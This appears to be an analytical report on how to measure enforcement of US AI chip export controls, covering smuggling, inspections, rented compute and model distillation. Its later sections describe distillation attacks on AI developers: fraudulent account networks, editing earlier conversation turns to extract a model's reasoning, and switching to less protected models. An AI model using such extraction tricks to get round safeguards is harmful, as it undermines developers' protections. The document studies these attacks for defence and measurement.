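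One could read the seizures as proof that the control works. Officers opened the crates, recognised the chips, had a law to apply, and connected two shipments four months apart. The Next Web took the June seizure as a sign that the controls "have teeth".

The seizures are equally good evidence that the traffic continues. One group lost $13 million of servers in June and was shipping more in October, so the loss, at least, did not deter it. It was also still using Malaysia as a transit point a year after the permit rule began.

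The two seizures, together worth about $25 million, reveal little about total smuggling because they are consistent with both a large trade and a much smaller one. As a rough calculation, if smugglers were still moving $1.6 billion a year through Malaysia, the average gap in 2024 and 2025, officers caught under 2% of it. If the permit rule had cut that traffic by 90%, they caught about 16%. By the break-even formula for smugglers, losing 2% of shipments raises the price they need by about 2%, which is trivial, while losing 16% raises it by 19%, which might matter.

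The number of servers is also a poor measure. It fell by more than half between June and October, but the total value barely changed. If customs valued both shipments in the same way, the October servers were much more powerful, since their average value of $407,000 is close to the legal price of a new eight-chip machine, while the June average of $180,000 is far below it.

If the two shipments had got through, they might not have affected the trade gap at all. Malaysia would probably have recorded no exports, because the goods were in transit. If they were bound for China, Chinese customs should have recorded them under the country where they were made. The trade gap can therefore miss the only kind of smuggling that Malaysian officials have publicly caught at the airport.

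### Testing the five-country rule

The US licence rule of November 2026 offers a better test than Malaysia's permit rule because it covers five countries at once (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) and analysts can still choose their method before seeing the results.

For each country, the analyst would calculate the ratio of the servers that China records importing to the servers that the country records exporting to China, in units as well as dollars. The customs codes should cover parts as well as complete servers, so that relabelling doesn't look like a fall. Laptops, which need no licence, would show whether the records themselves had changed. The effect of the rule is then

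change in the five countries' ratio ÷ change in the comparison countries' ratio

with each change first divided by the change for laptops. Suppose the ratio for Malaysian servers falls from 6 to 3, the comparison ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and laptops don't change. Malaysia's ratio has halved while the comparison ratio has grown by a quarter, so the result is 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4. The Malaysian ratio is 60% lower than it would have been if it had followed the comparison countries.

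Mexico is a reasonable comparison for servers. It is among the sources of Chinese server imports in Coyne's chart, it is far from the Southeast Asian routes, and the new rule doesn't cover it. South Korea could be the comparison for computer parts. Neither comparison is perfect, because a broker could move to either country.

A separate list should cover the places where smuggling might move. It should include Vietnam and India, because C4ADS traced shipments through them, and Hong Kong, because so many of those shipments ended there. It should also include the United Arab Emirates, which organised smugglers had used, according to a source quoted in Coyne's slides. Japan is a less obvious candidate, but Taiwan suspects smuggling through it, according to a Straits Times headline from June. The displacement quotient would then compare the change in these places with the change in the five,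 just as it compares the streets around a police operation with the streets it targets.

| Ratio in the five countries | Ratio on the possible new routes | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same | The rule reduced smuggling |
| Falls | Rises | Smugglers changed routes |
| Falls | Falls | Chinese demand for smuggled chips fell, or the rule also discouraged brokers elsewhere |
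| Stays the same | Stays the same | The rule had no effect that trade data can detect |

The possible new routes also help an analyst tell the rule's effect from a fall in demand. If Huawei's output grows and fewer Chinese companies want smuggled chips, the ratio will fall wherever smugglers operate. Mexico's won't, because it presumably has little smuggling, so an analyst who used only Mexico for comparison would credit the rule with the fall in demand. It would also help to follow the monthly world totals of AI-related imports that the Federal Reserve (2026) publishes, since a worldwide slump could shrink trade on every route.

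By 13 November, before BIS filed the rule, bankers were telling Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled, so the rule's effects began early. Data centres that already exceed its threshold have until February 2027 to get a licence. Comparing March to October 2027 with the same months of 2026 would avoid both the transition and seasonal swings. Malaysia's own permit rule was in force in both periods, so it wouldn't distort the comparison.

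Five countries are too few for the usual formulas for statistical error to be reliable. The researchers in Bogotá dealt with a similar problem by simulating their random assignment. An analyst could calculate the same ratio for, say, 29 exporting countries that the rule doesn't cover. If Malaysia's ratio fell more than all of theirs, chance alone would produce that result about once in 30 times. The comparison would have to leave out countries that send China only a handful of servers, possibly including Brazil, because one shipment could change their ratio sharply.

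Naming the countries, codes and dates in advance makes it harder for the analyst to choose them to fit the results, but it also lets brokers see which codes to avoid. The analyst could deposit the full plan with a university or journal and publish only the countries and dates until the results are ready.

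## Inspections, the Supermicro case and random checks

Officials can check a server's location more directly by visiting the data centre than by studying prices or customs records. But the Supermicro prosecution casts doubt on whether passing an inspection means the servers are there. US government auditors have also found that BIS has no consistent way of choosing which exports to check.

### The Supermicro servers

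In March 2026 prosecutors charged Supermicro co-founder Liaw, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and an outside broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. They allege that a front company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that much of this hardware went on to China (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October (*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, AsiaOne, 2026). Liaw denies the charges, and the manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

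The Bureau of Industry and Security's annual report describes the whole $2.5 billion as servers that the defendants conspired to export to China. Prosecutors give only one figure for servers that arrived there, at least $510 million over a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The value of the diverted servers could therefore be anywhere from a fifth of the $2.5 billion to all of it.

Prosecutors also allege that the group used dummy equipment to satisfy auditors from Supermicro and, later, inspectors from the Commerce Department. They haven't said what either set of visitors concluded. But if an inspector accepts a fake, the agency counts the site as compliant, so what it records is

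recorded failure rate = true violation rate × share of violations that a visit exposes

Suppose 10% of sites have diverted their servers and inspectors detect 40% of those violations. Then 4% of sites fail inspection. If better training raises the detection rate to 80%, the failure rate doubles to 8%, even though diversion hasn't increased.

Audits can be useful even when a smuggler passes them. The alleged scheme needed thousands of replicas and a rented warehouse, which cost money, and surveillance cameras recorded people preparing the fakes. But if the allegations are true, audits didn't deter the group. The case also gives little support to the idea that the industry can police itself. A letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Banking Committee, disputes the claim that chip buyers "monitor themselves".

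### Counting stock against sales at Megaspeed

An inspector who knows how many chips a company bought can check whether that many are there. At Megaspeed, Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, 37% fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed had imported. Those imports were worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Thairath Online relays from Bloomberg.

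This subtraction is a harder test to pass than a visit that only confirms that some servers exist. But it depends on someone counting every site at about the same time, and missing chips may have an innocent explanation, such as a legal resale or storage somewhere the inspectors didn't visit. According to an October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office, US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Those chips weren't running, but nobody had smuggled them.

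Counts from site visits can also conflict with import figures. More than half of Megaspeed's imports were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but Nvidia employees who visited saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which also relays Bloomberg's reporting. That number is hard to reconcile with the 86,000 unless the employees saw only some of the sites or visited at a different time.

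Electricity use offers a separate check. US officials noticed that Megaspeed's imports didn't fit the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. A server with eight of these chips draws roughly 10 to 14 kilowatts at full load, so 136,000 chips would need about 170 to 240 megawatts before cooling. A site's power bill can't prove which chips are running, but a warehouse full of replicas would stand out because replicas draw no power.

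The count also goes out of date. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives a timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. The departments haven't published what the agents counted. According to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg later found $787 million of Nvidia imports by Megaspeed dated after the cut-off, about 17% of the $4.6 billion. Some of these goods may already have been in transit or have come from other sellers, but a count in June 2025 would have missed them all.

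Nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce stopped its own inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. But the Commerce and Justice Departments say that Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June 2025 visit. Either way, a gap of 50,000 chips has not yet led to a recorded case, so a count of indictments would not include Megaspeed.

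### What 1,840 checks can show

In fiscal 2025, BIS made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, an average of about 25 per country. Only 54 took place before shipment, when officials could still have stopped the export, and the other 1,786 took place afterward.

These checks cover every kind of controlled product, and BIS doesn't publish how many involved AI chips or how many buyers failed. Even a published failure rate wouldn't represent the whole market, because BIS staff choose to check the exports that look most suspicious. A high rate could mean that diversion is common or that the staff are good at spotting it.

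An audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), gives a rare look at the results:

| Fiscal year | Checks | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 174 | 143 (82%) | 2 (1%) | 29 (17%) |
| 2023 | 502 | 401 (80%) | 36 (7%) | 65 (13%) |

"Unfavourable" means that the officer found signs of a violation. "Unverified" means that the officer couldn't finish the check, for example because the buyer wouldn't cooperate or had no office at the address. Over the two years, 5.6% of checks were unfavourable. If every unverified buyer had also broken the rules, the failure rate would be 19.5%, so the result depends more on the unverified cases than on the unfavourable ones.

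The unfavourable share rose sixfold in a year. Perhaps diversion to Russia grew after the new controls of February 2022, or perhaps BIS staff learned where to look. We can't tell from the records, because staff didn't keep the analysis behind their choice of targets. One specialist searched exports from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. Most of those the auditors interviewed didn't know about or use BIS's main guide to choosing targets.

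BIS's case system also lacked supporting records for 111 of the 157 checks that the auditors examined closely, and staff couldn't find any documents for seven checks. The auditors concluded that BIS has "no real ability to measure" how much the checks improve compliance. As early as 2012, officials told GAO that the enforcement and intelligence agencies had no formal way to compile statistics on trends in illegal transshipment.

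Checks on exports to China are even rarer. BIS selected 642 of about 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment checks in fiscal 2020 to 2024, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). That is about one in 14,600, though most of the 9.3 million were presumably harmless. BIS never carried out 23 of the 642 checks. Another 76 stayed open past the deadline, half of them for more than a year. Because of the delays, staff failed to put the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks on a watch list. They also opened no investigative lead for five checks, which may be among the 13. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors.

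BIS accepted both recommendations in the China audit and four of the six in the Russia audit. Better record-keeping would make BIS's results easier to interpret, but it wouldn't make a sample of suspicious exports representative.

### What random selection would add

A March 2026 letter from Senator Cotton's office quotes Kessler as saying BIS fears that the smuggling it catches is "just the tip of the iceberg". Random checks are the standard way to find out how much smuggling there is in total.

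The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses random checks to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It chooses most audits with a scoring formula that flags tax returns likely to contain errors, but its National Research Program picks returns at random, with more from high earners and people with complicated finances. The IRS weights the results to represent all taxpayers and adjusts for income that its auditors fail to find, partly by comparing how much different auditors uncover. It also uses the results to improve the scoring formula.

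BIS could do the same with a list of sites that should hold controlled chips. Nvidia and the server makers know who bought their products, and BIS has already asked Nvidia for such records in the Megaspeed case. A front company would be on that list, since it has to buy the chips before it can send them on.

Random checks would find fewer violations than targeted ones. If 6% of suspicious buyers and 2% of randomly chosen buyers fail, moving 430 checks a year to random selection would uncover about 17 fewer violations. In return, BIS would learn the failure rate among randomly chosen buyers, which it doesn't know now. It would also learn how much its targeting helps, which would be very little if randomly chosen buyers failed almost as often as suspicious ones.

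Random selection might also deter more, because smugglers can't reduce their chance of a visit by looking ordinary. If BIS visited 430 of 2,000 sites each year at random, any one site would have a 52% chance of a visit within three years.

### How many random checks

When checks find no violations, a simple calculation gives a ceiling on the true rate. If a share p of sites are violating, the chance that n random checks all miss them is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

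p = 3 ÷ n

If 100 random checks find no violations, the true violation rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. If 1,000 find none, it is below about 0.3%. With one violation among the 100, the upper bound rises to about 4.7%, and with two it rises to about 6.2%.

This assumes that visits expose every violation at the sites checked. If they expose only 40% of violations, as in the example above, the ceiling after 100 clean checks is 3% ÷ 0.4, or 7.5%. If a smuggler's fakes always work, even 1,000 clean checks are no evidence that violations are rare. BIS could estimate the share of violations that visits expose by sending a second, more thorough team to a random tenth of the sites that passed.

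Detecting a change takes more checks than setting a ceiling. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant fall from a rate p1 to a rate p2, at the usual 5% level, the number of random checks needed in each year is about

n = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p1 − p2)²

For a fall from 10% to 5%, that is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430.

| Fall in the share of sites diverting chips | Random checks needed each year |
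|---|---|
| 10% to 2% | 130 |
| 10% to 5% | 430 |
| 10% to 7.5% | 2,000 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 900 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 |

BIS could make the 430 checks a year needed to detect a fall in diversion from 10% to 5%, since that is less than a quarter of the checks it made in fiscal 2025. With only 100 checks a year, it would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting that fall. Detecting a fall from 10% to 7.5% would take more checks than BIS makes for all products together. Fewer checks would be needed if there were few sites to choose from. If only 600 sites abroad held controlled chips, about 250 checks a year would be enough to detect the fall from 10% to 5%.

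### Counting chips instead of sites

The share of sites that break the rules can be a very misleading guide to the share of chips that go missing. Suppose 990 small sites have 100 chips each and ten large ones have 10,000 each. If the ten large sites send all their chips to China and the small ones send none, only 1% of sites are breaking the rules, but half of the chips are gone. A random sample of 100 sites would miss all ten large ones about a third of the time, and BIS would then correctly announce that fewer than 3% of sites were diverting chips, without detecting that half of the chips were gone.

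The example is plausible because the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations account for most of the computing power in the known cases. BIS should therefore make each site's chance of selection proportional to the number of chips it is supposed to hold.

The neatest way to do this is for BIS to draw 100 serial numbers at random from sales records and ask to see those chips, wherever they are. Large sites would automatically get more visits. If inspectors found all 100, probably fewer than about 3% of the chips sold would be missing, even if all the missing ones had come from one company. The inspectors would have to confirm that each chip was genuine, since a label is easier to copy than a working processor. The sample could also weight chips by computing power, so a B300 would count for more than an A100.

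Diplomacy limits these checks. BIS schedules its visits with foreign governments and notifies them or the companies beforehand, which gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. Some governments may allow a visit to a suspect but object to random checks that include respectable companies. Each refused visit counts as unverified. If 14% of a random sample went unverified, the same share as in the Russia checks, BIS couldn't claim a violation rate below 14% without making assumptions about those sites. C4ADS also wants officials to verify buyers after the sale, though it doesn't specify random selection.

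### Test purchases

Inspectors look for chips after they have been sold, but undercover buyers can test whether a smuggler could get them in the first place. In 2009 GAO investigators set up a fake company and bought sensitive military and dual-use items from American suppliers, including night-vision scopes and electronics that can be used in nuclear weapons. They also mailed dummy versions of some items abroad, and officials didn't stop them. The test showed weak points, but the investigators chose only a small number of items, so it couldn't estimate the share of illegal orders that would succeed.

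Test orders for AI servers, placed with randomly chosen sellers, would show what share of the orders that sellers should refuse get through. BIS could also use them to estimate a detection rate. If sellers refused all of 100 test orders, that would suggest that fewer than about 3% of such orders get through. If the refusal rate rose each year on orders of similar difficulty, sellers would probably have become more careful, perhaps because of penalties such as Cadence's.

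The test would be weakest at detecting violations by insiders. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that a co-founder and a manager steered the orders and deceived the company's own compliance staff. An undercover buyer without inside help would have had to deal with the compliance staff, who might have refused the sale, and the company would then have passed the test. Sellers who know that tests are under way may also scrutinise unfamiliar customers while continuing to serve old ones. A government buyer may be more or less convincing than a professional smuggler, so the refusal rate in the test may differ from the rate smugglers face.

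### Chips that report their location

Location verification would let officials check chips without visiting them. In the most discussed design, a computer at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a key that only it holds, and the computer times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a computer in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. The method can therefore show that a chip isn't in Shenzhen, but not which building it is in.

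The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have some form of location verification and exporters to tell BIS when they learn of diversion. Congress hadn't passed it by May 2026, when Gerut counted it among eight pending bills on advanced AI and export controls.

Nvidia has objected to building controls into its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that hidden access or a remote off-switch would create a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. That argument is strong against an off-switch but weaker against a signed reply to a timing request, which doesn't let anyone control the chip, although any added feature can contain bugs. Nvidia is probably just as concerned about losing sales. Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown features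 in the H20, and customers elsewhere may not want chips that send information to the US government either. Later that year Nvidia developed software that lets data centre operators see where their own chips are, but it is optional, so smugglers would not use it.

A mandatory system would come close to a continuous census of new chips. It wouldn't cover the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers are thought to have moved already, unless Nvidia could add the feature to older models through a software update. The system would also fail if someone extracted a chip's secret key, because another machine could then respond in that chip's place.

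Chips that do not respond to location checks are harder to measure. Suppose 100,000 chips are registered and 97,000 respond from permitted places. The other 3,000 may be broken, switched off, on a network without internet access or in China, so the share diverted is between zero and 3%. Inspectors could narrow this range by choosing 100 of the unresponsive chips at random and trying to find them. If 40 were missing, the best estimate would be 1,200 diverted chips, or 1.2% of the total. Officials would learn more from these 100 visits than from 100 visits to sites chosen from the whole list, because the chips that respond have already been located.

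## Remote computing and copied models

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not who is using it. A Chinese company can rent that chip over the internet, or it can copy an American model by training its own model on the American model's answers. Customs officers can't detect either method by inspecting shipments. Both can grow while smuggling falls, so someone who counts only smuggled chips could mistake a change of method for deterrence.

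### Rented chips

ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies rent 1,026,000 H100e of computing power abroad, more than twice what it estimates they have smuggled. Epoch AI rightly leaves rented chips out of its smuggling figures, since renting was generally legal until November 2026.

If tougher enforcement had kept out a third of the smuggled chips, or about 150,000 H100e, Chinese companies could have replaced them by renting 15% more. Smuggling would have fallen, perhaps because brokers feared prison, but the companies would have had as much computing power as before. The extra renting would be very hard to detect, because the 90% range for the number of rented chips is 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e.

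That range is wide because of ChinaTalk's method. It adds up data centres that Chinese companies have built or used abroad, including projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia. The biggest variable is a cluster in Johor that involves Oracle, the American cloud company, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk then multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered renting. This multiplier is as hard to check as Epoch AI's detection rate for smuggling. ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

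ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. A reader replied that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle. The reader seems right, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre. BIS evidently thinks rented chips are useful for training, since stopping such training is a stated aim of the November rule.

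### What rental records could show

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule as requiring data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect owners. This should produce records of who the customers are, but it won't produce a measure of deterrence unless someone collects the same facts from every data centre.

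Four facts about each customer would be enough for a useful comparison: where its ultimate parent company is headquartered, the type of chip it used, the hours it used them, and the largest number of chips it ran on a single job. Hours matter because renting 10,000 chips for a month provides as much computing as renting 833 for a year. The size of the largest job helps separate training from everyday use, since companies train large models on thousands of connected chips at once but can answer users' questions on many small groups of chips.

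Data centres would also have to recover these facts for the months before the rule, probably from old invoices. An analyst could then compare Chinese-owned customers with other customers of the same data centres. If Chinese-owned customers used 40% fewer hours in 2027 than in 2026 while the others used 20% more, the Chinese total would be half (0.6 ÷ 1.2) of what it would have been had it grown at the same rate as the others.

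Some of that fall could come from customers avoiding the rule. Its threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, so a company could rent 700 at each of several data centres. If many contracts appeared just below the threshold in 2027, and few had been that size in 2026, customers would probably be splitting their orders. They couldn't replace all their rented computing this way. If the limit applies to each data centre as a whole, fitting ChinaTalk's 1,026,000 H100e under it would take about 1,350 data centres.

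A Chinese company could also rent through a shell company whose recorded parent is in another country. The records would then show fewer hours rented by Chinese customers and more by new customers with unclear ownership, so the analyst should track new customers separately.

ChinaTalk recommends that the government require cloud companies to identify their customers, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. Even with perfect rental records, the analyst would also need to track smuggling, because making chips harder to rent makes smuggling them more profitable.

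### Controls on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to meet the terms of a licence exception for weights, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). BIS dropped the rule days before the May deadline, so there is no enforcement record for judging whether the weight control would have deterred anyone.

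Thefts of model weights would be hard to count. Nvidia could compare the chips it found at Megaspeed with the chips Megaspeed had imported, but someone who steals a model copies a file, so nothing goes missing. A year with no recorded thefts could mean that nobody stole a model or that nobody noticed.

Most known copying doesn't involve model weights. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS has historically held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export as long as they can't download it. Apart from the Trump administration's 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models, the companies' own terms of service have mostly determined what counts as a violation.

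### What AI companies have reported

Distillation is training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often use this standard technique to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that covertly distill a competitor's model. The most valuable training material is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a model trained on the full reasoning of its Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a programming test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries.

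In February 2026 the three leading American developers all complained publicly about distillation. OpenAI told lawmakers that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using it to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google published an account of the threat to its own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

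By September Anthropic had counted far more. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five. The last column shows each total divided by the length of the period.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
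| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. The higher average may only mean that Anthropic measured DeepSeek during a busy two-week period.

OpenAI instead reports banning between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the rate rose noticeably in the summer, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), which covers an OpenAI post from November. OpenAI removes whole networks of linked accounts at once, so a single discovery could add thousands to the weekly figure.

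In a September advisory, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese companies of model distillation. The list includes StepFun, which Anthropic doesn't mention, but not Xiaomi or SenseTime, which Anthropic accuses. China's commerce ministry called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

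The advisory contains at least one mistake about dates. It says DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models by copying others, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025. Neither of those two models had been released by mid-2025, and DeepSeek released R1 early that year. The broader accusation may still be right, since the companies have their own evidence, but the advisory isn't a reliable record of who copied what and when.

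### Why bans can rise

The identity for recorded cases applies to accounts too, since the number of bans depends on how many fraudulent accounts people open and what share the company detects. But bans add a complication because they cause new attempts. Anthropic says that when it bans one account, another takes its place.

Suppose a developer needs 3,500 working accounts at all times, about the number Alibaba used at its peak. It has to replace each account that Anthropic bans, so

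bans per week = working accounts × 7 ÷ average life of an account in days

| Average life of an account | Bans per week |
|---|---|
| 30 days | about 820 |
| 7 days | 3,500 |
| 1 day | 24,500 |

In every row the developer has the same number of accounts and could be copying the same amount. If the company became 30 times faster at finding accounts, its bans would rise 30-fold. OpenAI's figure of thousands to tens of thousands a week could therefore come from many campaigns or from quick detection of one large campaign.

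The number of accounts is also a poor measure of how much someone copies. On Alibaba's peak day, over 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges, or around 860 per account. Moonshot used 5,380 accounts to send almost 300,000 requests in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day.

Counting exchanges is better, but those totals also depend on detection. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told lawmakers in a letter that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. If that count was complete, the September total implies at least 122 million more in the eight weeks from 6 June to the end of July, or 2.2 million a day. The campaign could have reached that rate, since it peaked at nearly 3 million a day, but its average would have had to more than triple for the whole eight weeks. Anthropic may also have linked more of the spring traffic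 to Alibaba later. The published totals don't show how much of the increase is new copying and how much is better detection.

### A 90% fall in copying

Anthropic's later *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) comes closer to measuring an outcome. It says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. One safeguard stops people who open new accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation to trick Claude into revealing its reasoning.

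This is much more informative than a ban count. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up sales of trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) to get this result. But Anthropic can only measure extraction that it recognises. Suppose it used to see 80% of the copying and now sees only 20%, because the remaining distillers hide better. If the copying it sees has fallen from 100 units to 10, a 90% drop, the true amount has fallen from 125 to 50, a 60% drop.

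The remaining copying might also be enough for significant gains. If Alibaba's exchanges fell by 90%, about 15 million would remain over three months, almost as many as Anthropic attributed to all three developers in February. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could provide such gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

Most of the fall is probably prevention, because the safeguards make the attempts fail. The best evidence that a developer gave up is Zhipu's attempt to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top public model. After Anthropic's safeguards got in the way, Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protection.

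Bans alone are a weak punishment. If a fraudulent account cost $20 to set up, which is only a guess, replacing all 24,000 accounts from the February report would cost $480,000, or about three cents per exchange. That is tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading model. 许 reports that since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for many of the requests it blocks. This penalty is small but nearly certain, and research on crime suggests that kind deters better, though it won't deter anyone who pays with a stolen credit card.

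### Prices, return times and test purchases

Chinese users who can't open an account with an American developer can buy access from resellers known as "transfer stations". The price of that access should rise if bans make the business more expensive. For example, a $20 account that lasts for 1,000 exchanges adds two cents to the cost of each. If the developer starts banning accounts after 100 exchanges, that rises to 20 cents.

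Unlike smuggled chips, resold access may be cheaper than the legal product, since some resellers use stolen payment cards and others share one subscription among many people. Changes in the resale price are therefore more informative than the difference between it and the official price. It would also help to know which model the customer gets, because a reseller could keep the price down by secretly supplying a cheaper one.

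The time a banned user takes to return is another measure of how much a ban disrupts them. Anthropic reports that one operator, who ran a platform for researchers in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, was back within days. But a company can only time the returns it recognises. If users come back after three days and the company takes 40 days to identify them, a careless analyst could report a return time of 40 days.

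Researchers could avoid that problem by buying access from randomly chosen resellers and sending harmless questions, each containing a random code. The American developer would then search its logs for the codes and check whether it had already flagged the accounts that sent them. If it had flagged 30 of 100 independent test accounts, its detection rate for resold access would be about 30%, with a 90% range of 23% to 38%. Researchers could repeat the purchases daily after a mass ban to see how quickly each reseller recovered, and record the price each time.

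This test wouldn't cover developers that run their own networks of accounts. It would also miss developers that buy conversations other people have had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route much harder to stop than direct attacks. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. The users in those conversations may have done nothing wrong, so there may be no suspicious account to ban.

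OpenAI has also tested its defences by having six AI models try to extract reasoning from its systems, according to 新智元. The share of attempts that succeed is a good measure of the defence because it doesn't depend on how many real attackers there are, but it doesn't show whether anyone has stopped trying.

### Common counting rules and government action

The companies' numbers would be much more useful if they counted in the same way. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an industry group, classifies the methods that attackers use, which is a reasonable starting point. A counting rule would also have to settle several practical questions:

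- The unit should be the amount of text extracted, with reasoning counted separately, because accounts and exchanges vary so much in size.
- Companies should report every calendar quarter, so that nobody can compare a busy fortnight with a three-month average.
- They should record copying under the date it happened and revise old quarters as they learn more. OpenAI disclosed one campaign on 30 September that had begun in early July.
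- They should separate training data from other misuse. Anthropic's totals include customer questions that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed to Claude, and Moonshot may have saved only some of the answers for training.

Companies may hesitate to agree on such rules because they are competitors. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) says that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited how much information companies share about distillation, and recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance.

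In a memo of 23 April 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mainly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" copying. He promised that the government would help AI companies coordinate, share information with them and explore ways to hold the groups accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible and the networks that supply them with accounts. It would also create a public list of attackers, require annual updates for three years, and allow but not require the president to freeze the attackers' assets. In November OpenAI was still calling on Congress to legislate.

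Just Security sees the annual assessments as a way to establish a consistent method, which the public evidence lacks. But a longer list of attackers would be as ambiguous as a larger number of bans. The assessments would be more useful if officials also estimated how much each developer gained from copying. The bill calls for them to examine this, and nobody has shown it publicly.

### When open models are good enough

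Even an accurate count of copying could fall for a reason unrelated to enforcement. If an open model is almost as good as the best closed one, a developer can download it and train on its answers without fake accounts or stolen cards, so fewer developers would bother to copy closed models.

Earlier copying may have helped create that alternative. Just Security cites an analysis arguing that a few Chinese developers extract capabilities from American models, and that other Chinese developers then pick them up from published techniques and open models. One successful campaign could therefore supply many companies, so the total benefit from copying could grow even as the number of campaigns fell.

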